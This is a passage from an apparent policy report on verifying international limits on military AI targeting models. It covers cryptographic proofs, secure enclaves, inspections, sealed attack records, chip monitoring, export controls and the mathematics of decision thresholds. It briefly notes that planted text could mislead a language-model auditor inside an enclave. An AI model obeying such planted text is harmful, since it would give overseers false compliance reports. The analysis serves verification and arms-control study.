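A clean sample also leaves three holes:

- The state may have trained its model on a different dataset and committed to this one for show.
- The labels may be false. A transcript marked as a volunteer's recording may come from a wiretap, and a man labeled as a fighter may be a shopkeeper.
- The checker has now read 300 of the owner's secret records.

Better cryptography can help detect a wrong dataset and limit disclosure. It can't help with false labels, because a commitment locks in a label whether or not it is true, and the evidence against a false label lies outside the file. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) studies claims that depend on outside evidence and cites earlier proofs that there are limits to checking such claims efficiently, even when nothing needs to be kept secret.

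### Proofs of training data

A proof of training data links a model's weights to the dataset used to train it. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method in which software fingerprints the starting weights, the batch of data, and the resulting weights for each training step. The weights at the end of one step must match those at the start of the next, which makes it hard to insert an undeclared step between them. The system also reruns randomly chosen steps to check whether they give the recorded result.

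The chance of catching fraud by rerunning training steps is calculated the same way as for sampling records. If the system reran a random 1% of the steps, it would catch a trainer who had faked 300 of them about 95% of the time, but a trainer who had faked only one would nearly always escape. Liu and Sharma therefore designed a fingerprint that is computed by multiplying the weights by a fixed set of vectors. They prove that changing only a few weights always changes the fingerprint, so a cheater would have to alter many at once to keep it the same.

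Tests of the method covered language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. On the 2-billion-weight model, it added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use.

However, the method was built for researchers who want others to trust their published results, and rival states would find it harder to use. The fast version runs a scrambled program on the trainer's own computers and assumes that the trainer can't reverse-engineer it, but an intelligence agency might be able to. The checker also needs the model's starting weights. Most importantly, the checker can confirm that a particular item was left out only if it has the training data, and a ban on training with intercepted calls would require that kind of check.

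*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way to check a model while revealing less of its training data. The method reruns blocks of the training run inside protected hardware and compares them with recorded fingerprints. It has to allow for small numerical differences between the original and the rerun, so a cheater might be able to make small changes undetected.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

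Zero-knowledge proofs can show that a statement about a model is true while hiding the data, the weights or both. The owner runs a proving program on the committed files and a public statement, such as "the model with this fingerprint makes 12 errors on these 1,000 pictures". The program produces a short proof that anyone can check in seconds or less.

To make such a proof, the owner's software rewrites the model's calculation as a large set of equations. It commits to every intermediate value and combines the equations into polynomials, which the checker tests at random points. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points. Many systems choose from about 2²⁵⁶ possible points, so a false calculation has almost no chance of passing. Random masking hides the values from the checker.

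A proof of this kind can cover training. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the owner commits to a dataset and a set of weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. An auditor can then ask a question of their choice about the hidden data. In principle this solves two of the problems in the sampling example, because the proof covers the data actually used to train the model and nobody has to read a record.

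Proving every training step takes a lot of computation, so *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves a test result instead. The auditor and the owner agree on how to score the model, and the owner commits to the weights. The auditor chooses the test data only after this, so the owner can't tune the model to it. The owner then runs the test and proves the score without revealing the weights.

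The table shows what such proofs require. Most of the figures come from a review by Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. The developers used different hardware and settings, so the rows are only roughly comparable. A token is a word or part of a word.

| What the proof covers | Largest model | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Text that a language model generates | 31 billion weights | 0.02 seconds per token |
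| One pass of a model over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion weights | About 13 minutes |
| A score on test data that the auditor chose | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for 512 tokens, main operations only |
| One step of fine-tuning (further training) that changes only a small add-on | 13 billion weights | 2 to 4 minutes, for models of 3 billion weights and up |
| Training with a declared privacy procedure | 11 million weights | 0.3 to 8.5 seconds per training example |

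The 31-billion-weight result comes from the company Attestable, which used Google's Gemma 4 model. Attestable's system is about 20 times faster per token than the older system in the second row, so proofs of a model's answers are becoming practical even for fairly large models.

Methods for proving how a model was trained are further behind. Xia and colleagues report that proving a fine-tuning step takes about a thousand times as long as running it. For training from scratch, Liang and colleagues cite a 2024 system that takes about 15 minutes to prove each step for VGG-11, a modest image-recognition network. At that rate, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take over 100 days. Liu and Sharma cite a 2025 method that takes less than a second per step for a model with 10 million weights, so proving 10,000 steps would take under three hours.

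Generating a proof takes a lot of computation because AI chips are designed for fast, imprecise arithmetic on short numbers, while proofs need exact arithmetic, often on 256-bit numbers. A proof also has to account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-weight model, the software allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, so it has to handle the layers one at a time to fit on one processor.

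Many target-recognition models are much smaller than chatbots, so size may not be the main obstacle to proving their test results. But zkLLMPoT requires the auditor to show the test data to the model's owner. If a rival state tested a model on pictures of its own camouflaged launchers, it would reveal those pictures to the state it wanted to hide them from. The proof also covers only the data the auditor picked and doesn't show how the owner trained the model, so a hidden trigger would probably go undetected.

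Weaker proofs can be much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) cuts the time to milliseconds by checking random parts of the calculation, but this reveals parts of the model. That might be acceptable between a military and its vendor, but much less so between rivals.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is protected hardware that runs a program on hidden data and certifies which program ran. Both sides approve the program beforehand, and the owner loads the encrypted data. The chip returns the answer with a digital signature that covers the program's fingerprint. In the sampling example, an enclave could read the 300 transcripts and report only how many broke the rule. Enclaves are much faster than zero-knowledge proofs, so they can handle larger models.

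An enclave works like an information barrier on a chip and raises the same two worries. The data's owner fears a hidden leak, and the checker fears that the owner, who usually has the chip, will extract the secret key it uses to sign answers and sign false ones. Either side may also distrust the manufacturer. China, for example, might not want to load its targeting data into a chip from NVIDIA, an American company that makes widely used AI chips with enclaves.

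In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) see enclaves as a way for states to test each other's models, but warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. Their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, repeated the warning in its *Summary* (2026). The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group, considers the technology usable today on a limited scale for low-sensitivity data. It expects extremely sensitive data to require serious investment in data center security, and military targeting data surely belongs in that category.

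*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests using small computing clusters that both sides can physically guard. The report covers AI projects that use thousands of chips for months, but a small targeting model might need only one server, which would be easier to inspect and watch.

The approved program also has to recognize a violation. Simple software can compare file names or count records, but it can't judge whether a conversation sounds like an intercepted call. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes putting a language model inside the enclave as an auditor. The model reads the hidden files and answers true-or-false questions, and the hardware signs the answers. The model could make mistakes, or the owner could plant text in the files to mislead it. True-or-false answers can also reveal hidden data, because 20 well-chosen questions can single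 out one record in a million. Rivals would want to agree on the questions in advance and limit their number.

### A team that both sides trust

States could also let a jointly approved team with security clearances examine the data and weights at the owner's site. The team would leave with only an agreed statement, such as whether the model complied.

Unlike the cryptographic methods, human inspectors can investigate whether a label is true. If a house is labeled a command post, an inspector can ask for the intelligence behind the label and talk to the analyst who wrote it. The owner could forge that evidence too, but forging a consistent history for every label in a random sample is harder than entering a false label.

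Inspectors remember what they see, so the model's owner has to trust every member of the team for years afterwards. A proposal in War on the Rocks, an online defense journal, would limit this exposure by having a jointly run technical secretariat work mostly from narrow reports. The secretariat would request managed access to a site only when the evidence suggested a violation.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection of data centers as possible now, although it takes a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits, which include short-notice visits and destructive tests of hardware samples, are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible", according to earlier research the paper quotes.

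Between rivals, the team may be more useful guarding the equipment. Inspectors could open and test a few of the servers, watch the owner load the committed files into another, and choose the random sample, all without reading a record. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often make up for immature technology. This arrangement would not solve the problem of false labels, because nobody would check the records against what they describe.

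### Is the checked model the one in use?

A state could pass tests with one model and deploy another. Outsiders can't rule this out even for commercial chatbots. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that public documents and ordinary access were generally not enough to verify that a company was serving the same model it had evaluated.

For weapons, inspectors could pick drones at random from units in the field and compare the fingerprint of the installed weights with the one the owner committed to. But if the drone's own software calculates the fingerprint, a cheater can program it to return the expected number. Inspectors would have to read the memory with their own equipment, which the owner may refuse, or rely on a chip that won't run weights without an approved signature. Even then, a match doesn't rule out a second model in storage that a technician could load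 later.

Another approach is to check what the system did. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular output came from the committed model. Rerunning a sample of logged inputs takes less computation, but processors often give slightly different results on a second run, so a cheater could blame a mismatch on the hardware. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that the rerun reproduces the output exactly if the owner also records how many requests the processor was handling at once, so any mismatch means the check has failed. Rerunning covers only the outputs that the owner logged, and it must be done where the secret inputs are safe.

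Zero-knowledge proofs usually apply to a version of the model with its weights rounded to whole numbers, and that version has a different fingerprint from the original. The military would therefore have to deploy the rounded version or prove separately that the two behave alike.

After an update, the old certificate no longer applies. The owner has to commit to the new weights and repeat the tests. If the agreement restricts training data, the owner also has to prove what the update added. Proofs of fine-tuning suit this task because they can link the old fingerprint to the new one, and at least one system can combine the proofs of all the steps into a single certificate. At four minutes a step, an update of 1,000 steps would take nearly three days to prove on one processor. That would fit the 90-day cycle on which the 18th Airborne Corps improved its software, but not an overnight fix in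 wartime. An agreement could allow urgent updates and require the proof later, but the system would be unverified until then.

The timing of model updates also reveals information. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for proving the answers of commercial AI services, lists model updates among the things outsiders can still see. An enemy that saw a sudden run of updates to a military model could infer that its new decoys were working.

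## Checking weapons, records and computing instead of the model

Proofs about a hidden model require its owner to allow some kind of test on the weights or training data. Inspectors could instead check the weapon that carries the model, the record of each attack, or the chips used to train it. They could also question the people involved and monitor sales between states.

### What AI can command inside a weapon

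Mittelsteadt (2021) argues in *AI Verification*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), that an inspector doesn't need to read all of a drone's software to find out whether it can fire without a human. A drone has separate subsystems for navigation, sensing, communication and firing, and only a few of them matter to a rule about who may fire.

The owner would divide the drone into two kinds of zone. Quarantine zones stay closed, and inspectors assume they contain AI. Verification zones are open, so inspectors can read their code and trace where their instructions come from. If the rule is that only a human may order an attack, the subsystem that releases the weapon must be in a verification zone. The drone passes if the command to fire can come only from another verification zone that relays the operator's signal. It fails if the command could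 come from a quarantine zone, regardless of what the owner says about the software there.

The owner can separate two zones by not wiring them together, or by adding a checkpoint, a short program that lets some instructions through and blocks others. A checkpoint might let a navigation AI send the weapon target coordinates but not the command to fire. Inspectors would need to understand only the checkpoint and the firing software, while the recognition model and its training data stayed in quarantine.

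This avoids much of the conflict between transparency and security, but inspectors learn only that a person has to give the order, not whether the target marked on that person's screen is a tank or a tractor. Existing weapons also tend to have subsystems that are too interconnected to separate, so states would have to design the zones into new weapons. Mittelsteadt adds that checkpoints might slow a weapon down and that openness increases the risk of hacking.

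A quicker inspection would look only for AI chips. A firing subsystem that has no such chip and no connection to one is probably not under AI control. But ordinary processors can also run AI, usually more slowly. Mittelsteadt expects large, expensive weapons to need AI chips but accepts that small drones may not. *Machine Learning-Powered Artificial Intelligence in Arms Control* (Lueck 2019) describes ALPHA, an AI that ran on a $35 computer and flew simulated air combat against an experienced US Air Force colonel. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn 2025) treats the absence of an AI chip as strong evidence that a captured drone could not act autonomously, but ALPHA suggests that this evidence would be weaker.

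To detect changes after an inspection, inspectors could keep a fingerprint of the approved code and check it against the installed code on the next visit. Mittelsteadt also suggests a sensor that picks up the faint electromagnetic radiation a processor gives off as it runs. The sensor would learn the drone's normal patterns and raise an alarm when it detected an unfamiliar one, without reading any code. In research funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a similar method detected malware more than 99% of the time. Mittelsteadt's treaty sensor was still theoretical in 2021, and aging chips, power lines and radar jammers can alter the signal. A legitimate update would also set off the alarm, so inspectors would have to return after each one.

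### Limits on visible features

States could limit physical features of weapons that inspectors can check with a camera or a scale, and ignore the electronics. The INF Treaty did this by banning land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers whether or not they carried nuclear warheads, because a missile is easier to identify than its payload.

Inspectors could check a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles without examining the AI model, because bomb bays, machine guns and weapon mounts are visible from outside. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) calls this ban the best option for verification but says it is too late for one. Around 40 countries already have armed drones and won't give them up soon.

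A narrower limit may be more realistic. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology), the AI researcher Stuart Russell describes a 2019 meeting at which supporters and opponents of these weapons considered setting a minimum weight and explosive payload. Russell fears quadcopters that each carry three grams of explosive, enough to kill one person at close range. A state could pack them by the million into a shipping container. A minimum size would outlaw such swarms but still allow autonomous tanks, submarines and fighter aircraft. The St. Petersburg Declaration of 1868 set a precedent by banning exploding projectiles under 400 grams, and that ban still holds, at least approximately.

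Turkey's Kargu-2 drone carries about three pounds of explosive and might well be heavy enough to stay legal, even if its software often mistook farmers for soldiers. Russell also expects that manufacturers will keep pressing for smaller weapons and that a black market will develop. Lueck points out that the same software can run on many kinds of vehicle, so a limit on one kind may simply move the model to another.

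### A sealed record of each attack

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Gubrud and Altmann assume that nobody can verify that a drone has no hidden autonomous mode. The two physicists, members of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, therefore propose checking afterwards whether a human controlled each attack.

Suppose that a crew attacks a truck with a remotely operated drone. With some details from Altmann's 2024 update, the scheme would work like this:

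1. Before the attack, the state registers the drone with a treaty organization. Inspectors check two "glass boxes", one on the drone and one on the operator's console. These are recorders whose hardware and software anyone may examine.
2. The commander and the operator unlock the weapon with physical keys that carry their identity codes.
3. The operator selects the truck and gives the command to fire. The console saves what the operator saw, the commands, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls.
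4. The console's glass box stores a fingerprint of that file and the time of the command. The file itself stays with the state.
5. The drone's glass box detects the launch and stores the time and a fingerprint of the drone's own data. It also receives the console's fingerprint by radio, which shows that the two were in contact.
6. Inspectors periodically collect the fingerprints and times from both boxes.
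7. Months later, someone alleges that the drone chose the truck by itself. The organization asks the state for the file, uses the fingerprint to confirm that nobody has altered it, and checks that the operator's command came before the launch.

In the 2013 version, a record stays sealed unless there is enough evidence to justify suspicion. *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (Gubrud, 2014) adds a possible quota of random checks, which could catch violations that nobody had noticed.

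A reaction too fast for a human could raise suspicion that a weapon acted alone, as could a swarm that splits into more groups than a realistic number of operators could control. Kallenborn writes that if a drone's wreckage shows no apparent means of receiving remote commands, the drone very probably acted alone, although military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves.

The delay protects secrets, because old footage is less useful to an enemy, but it also means inspectors may discover violations too late. Mittelsteadt quotes a standard from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, that verification should detect significant cheating in time to deny the cheater any benefit. If inspectors open a file a year later, the war may already be over. The scheme could still deter violations and help establish who was responsible for a death.

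Altmann expects the extra cost to be small, since armed forces already record remote attacks routinely. But the proposal may reveal more than Gubrud and Altmann expect. They write that a stolen database of fingerprints would reveal nothing useful, but each fingerprint has a timestamp, so a thief could see how many attacks a force had made and when.

A state could cheat by using a drone it had never registered. The attack would leave no fingerprint, and investigators would need a wreck, a witness or an intercepted message to know there was anything to investigate. The state could also disable the box on a registered drone and blame battle damage. This excuse is easier to make for drones that blow themselves up on the target. Altmann proposes that these drones send their data to the control station before the attack, but there would be no record of what they did after the last transmission.

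A file can also match its fingerprint and still mislead, for example if the crew staged the video. If software picked out the truck and the operator pressed the button two seconds later, the file would be authentic but the operator's control would be nominal. Gubrud and Altmann try to prevent this by requiring commanders to have enough information to tell fighters from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment, though a recording can't show what a commander understood. Altmann wrote in 2024 that researchers still needed to study cheating systematically.

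The record also begins too late to explain many false positives. If a decision-support system had wrongly listed the truck as a target the day before, the footage would show a human crew attacking the listed truck. If a crewed aircraft carried out the strike, the scheme would not apply. States could also seal the target file, including the software's score and the name of the person who approved it, but that would go beyond the 2013 proposal.

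### Monitoring chips and data centers

Computing power is easier to monitor than software because it depends on physical chips. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centers, since only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. Inspectors would count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to check that none were removed. New chips could also report their location by responding to signals from servers in known places. The delay would show roughly how far each chip was from the server.

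Each data center would keep a register of what its chips did. If the register accounted for nearly all of the chips' working hours, too few would be left for a forbidden training run. Inspectors could test the register by rerunning some of the work, but they would need a computer that both sides trusted.

Checking computing suits large general models because training them takes many chips. The EU's AI Act uses a training threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a US framework used 10²⁶, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). Running 10,000 advanced chips at a sustained 400 trillion operations a second each would reach the European threshold in about a month.

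A small recognition model needs vastly less. Suppose that it takes 10 billion operations to process a picture, and that learning from the picture takes three times as many. If the model goes through 150,000 pictures, as many as people had labeled for Project Maven by late 2017, 100 times each, the total is

150,000 × 100 × 3 × 10¹⁰ = 4.5 × 10¹⁷ operations

That is about one 20-millionth of the European threshold. One desktop graphics card sustaining 20 trillion operations a second would finish the run in just over six hours. These figures are illustrative, but even a run 100 times larger would fall far below the threshold. A threshold low enough to catch such a run would also cover a great many ordinary computers.

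Such models also run on modest hardware. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) reports that Ukraine's military uses models with millions of weights, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models. They run on boards roughly one-fourteenth as powerful as NVIDIA's H200, a data-center chip.

Monitors could also detect the training of a general language model but miss its later adaptation for military use. *Mind the Gap* (2024) describes AI companies adapting their commercial models with military data, so the large training run is over before any secret data is used. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token. Tuning a model with 70 billion weights on a billion tokens of classified text would therefore take about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 1/24,000 of the European threshold.

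The thresholds are also becoming less useful for large models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that developers need less computation each year for the same performance and can transfer a large model's abilities to a smaller one. A state could also divide a secret run among several sites. Scher and Thiergart's most promising countermeasure is to restrict the data links between small groups of perhaps 128 chips. Each group could still run a model to answer users' questions, but the groups couldn't efficiently train a large model together.

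### Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence

Someone who labeled the training data may know things that counting chips would not reveal, such as whether a "volunteer's recording" really came from a wiretap. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programs to work for a wide range of rules. Baker and colleagues say whistleblowing could be effective even when developers use relatively small computing clusters, which makes it one of the few methods that suit small targeting models.

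*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes relying on whistleblowers, who could be anyone from AI researchers to the technicians who maintain the cooling systems. It predicts that they will come forward, because states would sign such an agreement only if concern about AI were widespread. That argument is weaker for targeting models. The teams may be small, their members can go to prison for revealing classified data, and many of them may believe the system protects their country. Gubrud and Altmann want national laws to make soldiers and citizens responsible for reporting violations, but a government that intended to cheat would have little reason to enforce those laws.

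Even so, the public learned most of what it knows about Lavender and Unit 8200's language model from people who talked to journalists. No treaty gave inspectors access at the time. The Israeli military denied the reports about Lavender, and such a dispute is hard to settle without the files.

Intelligence agencies may intercept orders to use autonomous weapons, or discussions of plans to use them. But publishing an intercepted message as proof would show a rival which channel to stop using, so a government may prefer to stay silent.

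### Export controls

Export controls apply to what leaves a country, so they don't check what its armed forces build for their own use. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explained in 2026 how these controls apply to AI. The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which exporting states coordinate their controls, provides the usual standards. An exporter may need a license for software "specially designed or modified" for a controlled item, such as a weapon. Training data and models can also count as controlled technology if they are "required" for the item to reach its controlled performance. States interpret these tests differently.

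Export controls usually do not cover basic learning algorithms, because they have so many uses. A dataset becomes easier to control as people select and label it for a particular purpose, so labeled tank pictures for a missile's guidance system might well need a license. According to SIPRI, many arms manufacturers create their own datasets, which makes the purpose easier to establish. But the controls generally exempt anything in the public domain, so a buyer can download an open model and train it further at home.

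"Catch-all" export rules can cover unlisted software, but mainly when it is for weapons of mass destruction or for military use in a country under a UN arms embargo. Enforcement is also difficult. Files cross borders without passing through customs, so authorities have to rely on audits and digital forensics, and some companies don't realize they are exporters. Brockmann suggests that states specify which uses of AI should trigger controls, such as integration into fully autonomous weapons.

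An export license doesn't show that a weapon's software works as advertised. The Future Society, an AI policy organization, found in a 2026 brief on African arms purchases that buyers often cannot verify functions that affect targeting. Transfer controls don't require an independent check of those functions. The brief recommends that buyers write enforceable conditions into their contracts and that African states build regional capacity to test compliance. These measures could protect a buyer, who possesses the weapon, but a rival would learn little from them.

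The table lists a rule that each approach could support and a likely way around it.

| Approach | Rule it could support | How a violator would escape |
|---|---|---|
| Open zones and checkpoints | Only a human can give a drone the command to fire | Change the software after the inspection |
| Search for AI chips | No AI in the firing subsystem | Run the AI on an ordinary processor |
| Code fingerprints and radiation sensors | No unapproved changes between inspections | Use a drone that inspectors have never seen |
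| Limits on visible features | No armed drones below a minimum weight | Arm small civilian drones once a war begins |
| Sealed attack records | A human controls every attack by an uncrewed weapon | Use an unregistered drone, or have operators approve whatever the software picks |
| Monitoring of chips | No training runs above an agreed size | Train a small model, or tune a large one that already exists |
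| Interviews and whistleblowers | Almost any rule, including a ban on certain training data | Keep the team small and threaten or coach its members |
| Intelligence | A ban on using autonomous weapons | Keep orders off channels that a rival can intercept |
| Export controls | No transfer of targeting data or models to certain buyers | Send the files undetected, or build the system at home from public parts |

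## How a decision threshold turns scores into targets and errors

A military that uses software to score people or objects as possible targets must choose a decision threshold, which is the minimum score at which the software treats a person or object as a target or passes the case on for action.

### Four possible results

Suppose that a system scores 1,000,000 people, of whom 1,000 are fighters and the rest are civilians. Each person ends up in one of four groups:

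| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fighter | True positive | Miss (false negative) |
| Civilian | False positive | True negative |

The system flags 90% of the fighters, which makes 900 true positives and 100 misses. The false positive rate is the share of all non-targets that it wrongly flags. At a rate of 1%, it flags 1% of 999,000 civilians, or 9,990 people. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are real targets, is then

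900 / (900 + 9,990) ≈ 8%

The list has about eleven civilians for every fighter, even with a false positive rate of 1%, because civilians outnumber fighters 999 to 1 in the population. Cutting the rate to 0.1% would leave 999 civilians on the list and raise precision to about 47%. For 90% precision, the system could flag only 100 civilians, a rate of about 0.01%.

The share of real targets in the whole population is the base rate, which is 0.1% here. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of fighters detected and *f* the false positive rate, then

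precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The same software can therefore do well in one place and badly in another. At a military camp of 1,000 people, half of them fighters, the system with the 1% false positive rate would flag 450 fighters and 5 civilians, a precision of 99%. Testers who use equal numbers of fighters and civilians will also get 99%, even if the military then runs the system on a whole city.

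### Moving the threshold

The figures of 8%, 47% and 90% assume that the system finds 900 fighters each time, so each higher figure would require a better system. Raising the threshold on one system removes fighters from the list as well as civilians, and the number of fighters removed depends on how much the two groups' scores overlap. For illustration, the table assumes that each group's scores follow a bell curve of the same width, with the curves far enough apart for the system to detect 90% of fighters at a 1% false positive rate.

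| False positive rate | Fighters flagged | Fighters missed | Civilians flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 698 | 302 | 999 | 41% |
| 0.01% | 456 | 544 | 100 | 82% |

At 90% precision, this system would miss about 630 of the 1,000 fighters. A commander who wanted more targets could lower the threshold, but lowering it from the bottom row's value to the top row's would double the number of fighters found and multiply the number of civilians flagged by 100.

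A threshold can also be much looser than it looks. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, imagines software that checks people for 1,000 suspicious signs, such as having been at a particular place. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each sign, and the software flags anyone who matches at least 15. The chance of matching 15 signs chosen in advance is about 3 in 10³⁵. But the software counts matches on any of the 1,000 signs, and an innocent person matches five on average, so it flags about 226 innocent people per million.

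Whether 226 false flags is a lot depends on the base rate. If the software also caught 900 fighters, its precision would be 80%. If the city held only ten real targets, 226 of 236 flags would be wrong even if the software caught them all. More data can also produce more false flags. By the same formula, checking 2,000 signs without raising the threshold would flag about 83,000 innocent people per million. A higher threshold would reduce that number, but Pollanen's calculation does not cover how many real targets the software would then miss.

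### What "90% accurate" can mean

A claim that a system is 90% accurate could mean at least four things, with very different results for the same million people.

| Meaning | Civilians flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| It finds 90% of fighters | Anywhere from none to all 999,000 | Unknown |
| It is right about 90% of fighters and 90% of civilians | 99,900 | 0.9% |
| It is right about 90% of all people | 99,000 to 100,000 | 1% at most |
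| 90% of the people it flags are fighters | One for every nine fighters flagged | 90% |

Accuracy over all people is especially misleading when targets are rare, because software that flagged nobody would be right about 99.9% of them.

Formal guarantees can have the same weakness. Conformal prediction gives each case a set of possible labels and guarantees that the sets contain the true label in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction*, tested it on 15 civilian datasets, including records of card fraud and truck failures. The guarantee could hold overall even when the sets contained the true label for less than 1% of the rare cases. Giving each class its own guarantee raised coverage of the rare class by an average of 61.7 percentage points.

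People often neglect base rates when they interpret a result. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the example of a mammogram that detects 80% of breast cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) criticizes the European Union's top court for failing to address the same problem in a ruling on the screening of air passengers.

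### A rule for choosing the threshold

One way to choose a threshold is to compare the costs of the two errors. Let *p* be the probability that a particular person is a fighter, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a miss. Flagging the person has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP, and not flagging has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN

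which rearranges to

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this rule. In an example from *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021), a false positive is four times as bad as a miss, so the threshold is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. If a false positive is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 0.99. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false positive, the threshold falls to 0.1, and the software will flag many people who are probably civilians.

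Only the relative severity of the two errors matters, so whoever sets the threshold has to decide how many missed fighters are as bad as one wrongly flagged civilian. Engineers can count both kinds of error but cannot measure that ratio, and the legal rule that people count as civilians in case of doubt does not supply a number. Someone with authority has to choose it. If nobody does, the software may apply a default, because standard learning methods implicitly use a threshold of 0.5, as Elkan points out. In targeting, that would treat wrongly flagging a civilian as no worse than missing a fighter.

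The ratio also depends on what happens after a flag. If an analyst takes a second look, a false positive may take only a few minutes to clear, so a low threshold makes sense. If the flag leads to a strike, the same threshold could result in many civilian deaths. Research on fraud and disease usually assumes that a miss is far worse than a false alarm, so a military that borrowed its methods would need to change the weights given to each error. These weights can also differ from case to case, and *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) notes that each record can have its own threshold. A man at home with his children would then need a higher score to be flagged than the same man alone in a field.

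Software can also refer doubtful cases to a person. Suppose the penalty is 9 for a false positive, 1 for a miss and 0.3 for a review. If the reviewer is always right, review has the lowest expected penalty for any probability between 0.3 and about 0.97. But reviewers make mistakes, so Singh and colleagues add the expected penalty for those mistakes to the penalty for a review. In targeting, that addition could be large, because a reviewer who reads the same misleading intelligence that the model used may well make the same mistake.

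### When a score is not a probability

The cost rule works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the cases scored 0.8 are targets. Silva Filho and colleagues trace the idea to weather forecasting. In a table from 1920, a forecaster put the chance of rain at 40 to 49% on 15 occasions, and it rained on 8 of them, or 53%. Judging calibration requires many cases with known outcomes, so one forecast or one strike is not enough.

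Many learning algorithms produce overconfident models. If only 60% of the people who score 0.9 are fighters, a commander who meant to accept one error in ten at that score is accepting four in ten. A score may also be useful only for ranking, and *To do or not to do* (2021) warns that the cost rule does not work with such scores. A rating from 1 to 100, like the one +972 Magazine's sources attributed to Lavender, might put people in a sensible order even if a rating of 90 does not mean a 90% chance that someone is a fighter.

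Developers can often correct this by running the model on labeled cases kept out of training, comparing the scores in each range with the share of those cases that were actually targets, and fitting a curve that converts scores into shares. The correction may fail once conditions change.

A change in the base rate alone can greatly change the probability that a score represents. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on a collection that is half fighters and half civilians, so a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that the person is a fighter. In the population of a million, where civilians outnumber fighters 999 to 1, the same score means odds of 9 to 999, a probability of less than 1%. A score would have to be about 0.9999 to mean a probability of 0.9. Elkan proves a general formula for correcting scores when the base rate changes. It requires knowing the true base rate, and it assumes that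 fighters and civilians each look the same as they did in the training data.

### What secret labels hide

All these calculations depend on knowing who is a fighter. A military may have confirmed only a few fighters, and developers often treat everyone else as a civilian for lack of a better label. In *Evaluating the Predictive Performance of Positive-Unlabelled Classifiers*, Saunders and Freitas (2022) review 51 articles on learning from such data and note that many popular measures cannot be calculated precisely unless every case is labelled.

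In the running example, testers would know that the system had flagged 10,890 people, and from the confirmed fighters they might estimate that it detects 90% of them. They still could not calculate its precision, which would be 8% if the population held 1,000 fighters, 2% if it held 200 and 25% if it held 3,000. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Jain, White and Radivojac, 2017) gives formulas for correcting such test results, but they need an estimate of the number of fighters, which in a war would also come from intelligence. A wrong guess can also affect which model developers choose, because treating every unlabeled case as a negative can lead them to pick the worse of two models, according to *Assessing binary classifiers using only positive and unlabeled data* (2015).

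Wrong labels can make a system look worse than it is, as well as better. If some people labelled as civilians are fighters, a few of the apparent false positives are correct. Jain and colleagues prove that random mistakes among the confirmed fighters also make a useful model look worse than it is. A military might therefore conclude that its real results are better than its measured ones.

That conclusion is reliable only if the mistakes are random. The proof assumes that civilians mislabeled as fighters resemble civilians in general, but intelligence errors can follow a pattern. Suppose that analysts count anyone who often phones a known fighter as a fighter, and that 100 of their 1,000 labeled fighters are really relatives, doctors or shopkeepers. A model trained on those labels learns the pattern and flags 90 of the 100. If the same analysts labeled the test set, the test counts those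 90 civilians as correct identifications. A larger test set from the same source would repeat the error. The military would need other evidence to find it, such as an investigation by people who had not seen the labels.

### The SKYNET slides

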